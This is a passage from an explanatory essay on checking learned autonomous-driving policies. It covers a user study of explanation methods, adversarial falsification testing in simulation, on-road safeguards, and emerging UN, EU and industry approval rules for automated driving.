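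The researchers recruited 100 people online. For each question, participants saw a moment from a game with an explanation and chose which of the four goals the agent was pursuing. Each person answered four questions for each of four kinds of explanation. The table gives the results, with the figures for guessing in the last row.

| What the explanation showed | Correct answers | People with at least 3 of 4 correct |
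|---|---|---|
| Video of the agent in a similar situation during training | 53.0% | 44 |
| Rewards the agent expected over the next 40 steps | 34.9% | 9 |
| Description of the agent's next action | 28.7% | 8 |
| Saliency map | 22.5% | 5 |
| None, if people guess at random | 25% | about 5 |

People shown saliency maps identified the agent's goal no better than by guessing, and their most common answer for each of the four goals was wrong. Towers and colleagues suggest that the parts of the screen people thought mattered for a goal differed from those that mattered to the network. People who saw the expected rewards did well mainly on the agent whose goal was to die, where 50.5% of their answers were correct. It was the only agent with negative rewards, so the minus sign revealed its goal. On the other three goals, they did little better than chance.

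The agent whose goal was to die is this study's closest example of a dangerous policy. Even with the videos, people identified its goal in only 45 of 100 answers. They thought it was hunting ghosts in 28 answers and trying to survive in 21. An engineer who made the same mistake about a car would think it had a sensible goal and might approve it.

The videos were the most successful explanation, although they least resemble an explanation of a network's reasoning. They show what the agent did in a similar situation, as a recorded test drive would. No group in the experiment simply watched the agents play, so the results don't establish whether selecting a similar moment from training was better than showing ordinary footage.

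### Confidence and trust

Participants in Towers and colleagues' study were often highly overconfident, and a reviewer who wrongly believes she understands a policy may not ask for more tests. More confident answers were more likely to be correct when participants saw the videos, but less likely to be correct when they saw descriptions of the next action. Participants' accuracy did not correlate with their ratings of how well they understood an explanation or how easy it made the task. A company therefore can't tell whether its explanations work by asking reviewers if they are helpful.

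Some research treats higher trust as a benefit in itself. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models* (2025) describes a study of whether explanations help people recognise why an agent fails, which is close to what a safety engineer needs. But the study's hypotheses also include higher trust in the agent, which is a bad result if the agent keeps failing.

A better measure would count approvals of safe and unsafe policies separately. Suppose that, without explanations, reviewers approve 60% of safe policies and 40% of unsafe ones. With explanations, they approve 90% and 70%. Trust has risen by 30 percentage points, but the reviewers are no better at telling the policies apart, and they now approve many more unsafe ones.

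The participants in these experiments mostly had little at stake and little time. Those in the Ms. Pacman study received £5 and typically finished in 14 minutes. An engineer who has worked on a car for a year should do better, because she knows which behaviour is normal and can run further tests. The intensive-care doctor who found errors in influential patient records relied on similar expertise. The results from online volunteers are still a warning, because a regulator or senior manager may know little more about the policy than the volunteers did.

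The task doesn't seem much easier for such volunteers when the agents are driving. In Septon and colleagues' motorway experiment, reward bars helped, but people still made many mistakes.

### The case for relying on tests

Results like these support the view that engineers should put their effort into testing rather than explaining the network. Testers can recognise a collision without knowing why the network failed or interpreting a heat map. Aviation and medicine also rely on trials to justify using many things that people only partly understand. On this view, an explanation may even be harmful if it leads someone to stop testing early.

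The obvious difficulty is that dangerous failures are rare, so random trips may take tens of thousands of attempts to reveal one. *Falsification* searches for them instead. Let d(x,t) be the distance between the car and the nearest road user at time t in scenario x. The program looks for a scenario in which this distance reaches zero:

find x such that the minimum of d(x,t) over the whole trip ≤ 0

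After each simulated trip, it uses the result to choose a more dangerous scenario. A miss of 2 metres is a better starting point for the next attempt than a miss of 20 metres.

In *Interpretable Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, a two-page AAAI conference abstract, Chang (2026) uses reinforcement learning for this search, training an adversarial driver to make the tested driving system crash. The tested system combines adaptive cruise control, which regulates speed, with a standard model for deciding when to change lanes. The program Scenic places the vehicles, and the MetaDrive simulator runs the traffic. The adversary earns a large reward for causing a collision and a further reward for driving forward fast, which encourages it to find unusual routes to a crash.

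Chang reports that the adversary learned to defeat the system's safety constraints and could still do so when the vehicles started in different positions. Testers do not have to specify the dangerous manoeuvres in advance, so the search is less limited by what they expect. The abstract gives no crash counts or comparison with other search methods, so it shows that the approach can work but not how well.

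Not every crash that an adversary causes reveals a fault in the tested car. Suppose both cars travel at 25 metres per second (90 km/h), and the adversary cuts in 5 metres ahead and brakes as hard as it can. If the car behind brakes equally hard after half a second, it needs a gap of 25 × 0.5 = 12.5 metres to avoid a collision, so no braking policy could have prevented this crash. Chang mentions that a colleague is developing measures of the quality of such counterexamples. A team needs these measures before it can use the method's results to compare driving systems.

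A search that finds nothing is also hard to interpret. The policy may be safe, or the search may have been too short or unable to produce the dangerous situation. A formal proof avoids this problem for the situations it covers, but most driving networks are too large for such a proof.

### Safeguards while the car is driving

A team can also accept that its tests will miss some faults and add a component that intervenes on the road. The component might brake whenever the time to collision (the distance to an obstacle divided by the closing speed) falls below a limit. It doesn't require an explanation of why the policy failed to brake.

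Simple measurements give useful warnings. GlobalAutoRegs, a website that summarises United Nations working papers on vehicle rules, describes a European Commission test of safety indicators using a dataset of 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. Distance to the vehicle ahead scored 0.883 at separating crashes from normal driving, and time to collision scored 0.832. A score of 0.883 means that, for a random crash and a random normal drive, the indicator ranks the crash as more dangerous about 88% of the time. This is good for a single measurement, but an emergency brake needs far fewer errors, because a false alarm on a motorway can also cause a crash.

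The safeguard may also act too late. Suppose a pedestrian steps out 12 metres ahead of a car travelling at 50 km/h, and the policy does not brake because there are no stripes. Even if the safeguard brakes instantly, the car hits her at about 18 km/h on dry asphalt (decelerating at 7 m/s²) and about 35 km/h on a wet road (4 m/s²). A policy that had recognised the pedestrian at the kerb could have slowed down earlier. The safeguard reduces the harm in both towns, but it can't fully replace the missing knowledge.

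As a final fallback, many systems stop the car somewhere safe. China's new mandatory standard for automated driving, GB 44721:2026, requires this fallback in new vehicle types from July 2027. According to GlobalAutoRegs, a car with conditional automation must try to stop at the roadside, or at least within its lane, if the human driver fails to take over. Such a rule covers many failures at once, but stopping at the roadside is not always safe. The Cruise taxi in San Francisco dragged a pedestrian while trying to pull over.

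### What explanations add to a search

A defender of explanations can accept all of this and still argue that they help testers decide what to test first. Suppose a simulator has ten variables, such as the weather, the paint on the road and the pedestrian's clothing, and each has five settings. There are then 5¹⁰, or about 9.8 million, combinations. If a saliency map or an internal feature suggests that the policy relies on stripes, the tester can start with the 25 combinations of stripes and pedestrian position. She should still reserve some tests for a broad search, because the explanation may have identified the wrong variables.

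Explanations can also suggest which scenes the simulator is missing. An adversary that controls only another vehicle can't erase a crossing or move a pedestrian away from it, however long it trains. If the simulator places pedestrians only at crossings, no search inside it can find that the policy relies on the crossing's stripes. An engineer who suspects this from an explanation can add the missing scenes.

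The second part of the reply is that a repaired system can pass the tests it once failed without the underlying fault being fixed. If a search finds ten crashes with pedestrians away from crossings, and the team retrains the car until it passes all ten, the car may now recognise pedestrians anywhere, or it may have learned to brake in front of the particular buildings in those scenes. An engineer can check by testing the car in the same scenes without the pedestrian, and then with the pedestrian on another street. Chang makes the same distinction, between finding what causes a system to fail and finding why it fails.

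The interpretability method in Chang's abstract concerns how a learning agent receives advice from a teacher, and the abstract doesn't yet connect this to why the tested cruise control crashed. The method extends Campbell and colleagues' introspective advising to continuous actions such as steering. It also replaces their fixed threshold, so that the teacher advises more often if the student performs better with advice than without it, and less often otherwise.

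One driving result illustrates what an explanation of transfer could offer. The teacher had learned on a straight road with no traffic, and its throttle control was poor on the student's road, which had curves and merging vehicles. The student became more cautious and drove more slowly. An engineer who saw this could conclude that the teacher's steering might be worth keeping but its speed control was not. The abstract does not report anyone using the finding to prevent a failure. The method's performance comparison may also miss rare crashes, as average return does.

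A fair objection to this reply is that editing a scene and watching the car is itself a test, so someone who relies on testing could include varied scenes from the start and never look at a saliency map. The map would then only help find the fault sooner. The two programming errors that Pankiewicz and Kowalczyk found with attributions show that this can happen, but nobody measured how long ordinary debugging would have taken. A direct comparison would plant known faults in several policies, give two teams of engineers the same time and simulator, and give only one team explanations. The researchers could then count the faults each team found and the faulty policies it approved.

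### What the rules require

Approval rules affect whether anyone outside the company examines such evidence. In June 2026 the UN forum that sets vehicle standards agreed on two related texts for automated driving systems. *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), by the Canadian law firm Bennett Jones, reports that one of them, Global Technical Regulation No. 26, was adopted on 24 June. *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026), from the legal blog Inside Global Tech, explains that a global technical regulation is a template. The countries that use it, such as the United States, China and Canada, decide separately whether to write it into their own law.

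The other text is a UN Regulation, which binds the countries that apply it. Japan, South Korea and the members of the European Union are expected to do so. The regulation, provisionally numbered 185, is still a draft. In a notice dated 30 July 2026, the United Nations (2026) gave the parties six months to object, and the draft will count as adopted unless more than one-fifth of them do.

Both texts centre on a *safety case*, a structured set of claims, arguments and evidence. According to Inside Global Tech, the manufacturer must show that its system is at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. UN News (2026) adds that manufacturers need an audited safety management system, credible test environments (including simulators) and continuous monitoring after release. NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026), from the US road-safety regulator, lists much the same contents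 in the draft, along with safe interaction between the vehicle and its user.

None of these accounts mentions a duty to explain a learned policy, but regulators have begun to discuss the gap. In an October 2026 paper that GlobalAutoRegs summarises, Japan raised concerns about end-to-end systems, in which a single network does everything from perception to driving decisions. It was concerned that people have little insight into how these systems make decisions, that the systems' behaviour is hard to reproduce, and that investigators may struggle to find the cause of an accident. Japan proposed considering whether such systems need their own requirements. The group that would draft any changes has until January 2029 to deliver its proposals.

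Approval authorities may also find it hard to assess an explanation. According to a proposal for a UN group on artificial intelligence, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *AI*, authorities lacked a frame of reference for auditing how manufacturers develop AI systems. A company could satisfy a vague demand for explanations with fluent text, and NVIDIA's experiments showed that a model's written reasons can improve while matching its driving less often. A rule requiring companies to predict the effect of specific changes to a scene, and to submit the test results, would be harder to satisfy without real evidence.

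In the EU, an authority must approve a vehicle type before a manufacturer can sell it. The EU's rules for fully automated vehicles require documents showing that the driving system is free of unreasonable safety risks. The EU AI Act of 2024 goes further for many other high-risk systems, requiring them to be transparent enough for users to interpret their output. Under Article 2, most of the Act, including this requirement, does not apply directly to vehicles under type approval. But the European Commission must take the Act's requirements for high-risk systems into account when it writes later vehicle rules. Those rules could therefore require driving policies to be interpretable.

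Industry standards add some detail. ISO 21448 (2022) covers hazards that arise when nothing has broken but the system's design can't handle a situation, such as a pedestrian away from a crossing. ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) applies safety engineering to artificial intelligence in road vehicles, including its training data. UL 4600, an American standard first published in 2020, requires a safety case for autonomous products. These standards are voluntary unless a law or contract refers to them. Manufacturers appear to have considerable freedom in choosing evidence, so they can use an explanation to support the safety argument, but they can also rely on tests and other analysis instead.

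### Assessment after transfer

The rules are clearer about retraining than about explanation. A UN paper summarised by GlobalAutoRegs describes a retrained system as a new version that the manufacturer must validate and verify again, and that needs a new assessment before it is sent to cars as a controlled software update. The paper describes regulatory practice and is not itself a rule. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Views on Artificial Intelligence* (2022), the UN's working party on automated vehicles likewise held in 2022 that new versions of AI software relevant to a vehicle's approval need approval.

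This principle may weaken. In October 2026 the Netherlands proposed regulating AI mainly through manufacturers' management systems. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the proposal would avoid re-approval of model updates. That would let manufacturers correct faults faster, but it would also remove an outside check when an update may have made a policy forget something it had learned. Two training runs on the same data can produce different results, and Atakishiyev and colleagues list this instability among four problems that machine learning poses for automotive safety, along with incomplete training data, unreliable error rates and a lack of interpretability.

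Transfer from simulation also gets some attention. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) describes a June proposal to make manufacturers document what each set of simulation tools covers and its limits. For the policy that learned to brake for stripes, an honest manufacturer would report that the simulator never showed pedestrians away from crossings, and an assessor could find that gap without examining the network.

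Zero-shot transfer is harder to catch, because the manufacturer moves the same weights to a new town without creating a new version. Whether anyone has to reassess the policy depends largely on its *operational design domain*, the conditions in which the manufacturer intends it to drive. If the safety case covers dry city streets up to 50 km/h, both towns may fit the description even though pedestrians behave differently in them. Under the UN texts, authorities should check that the manufacturer has considered reasonably foreseeable conditions. Under draft guidance, manufacturers should also account for national differences in what a careful driver does, but two towns in the same country can differ as much as two countries. An assessor could still discover the problem by asking where people cross the road.
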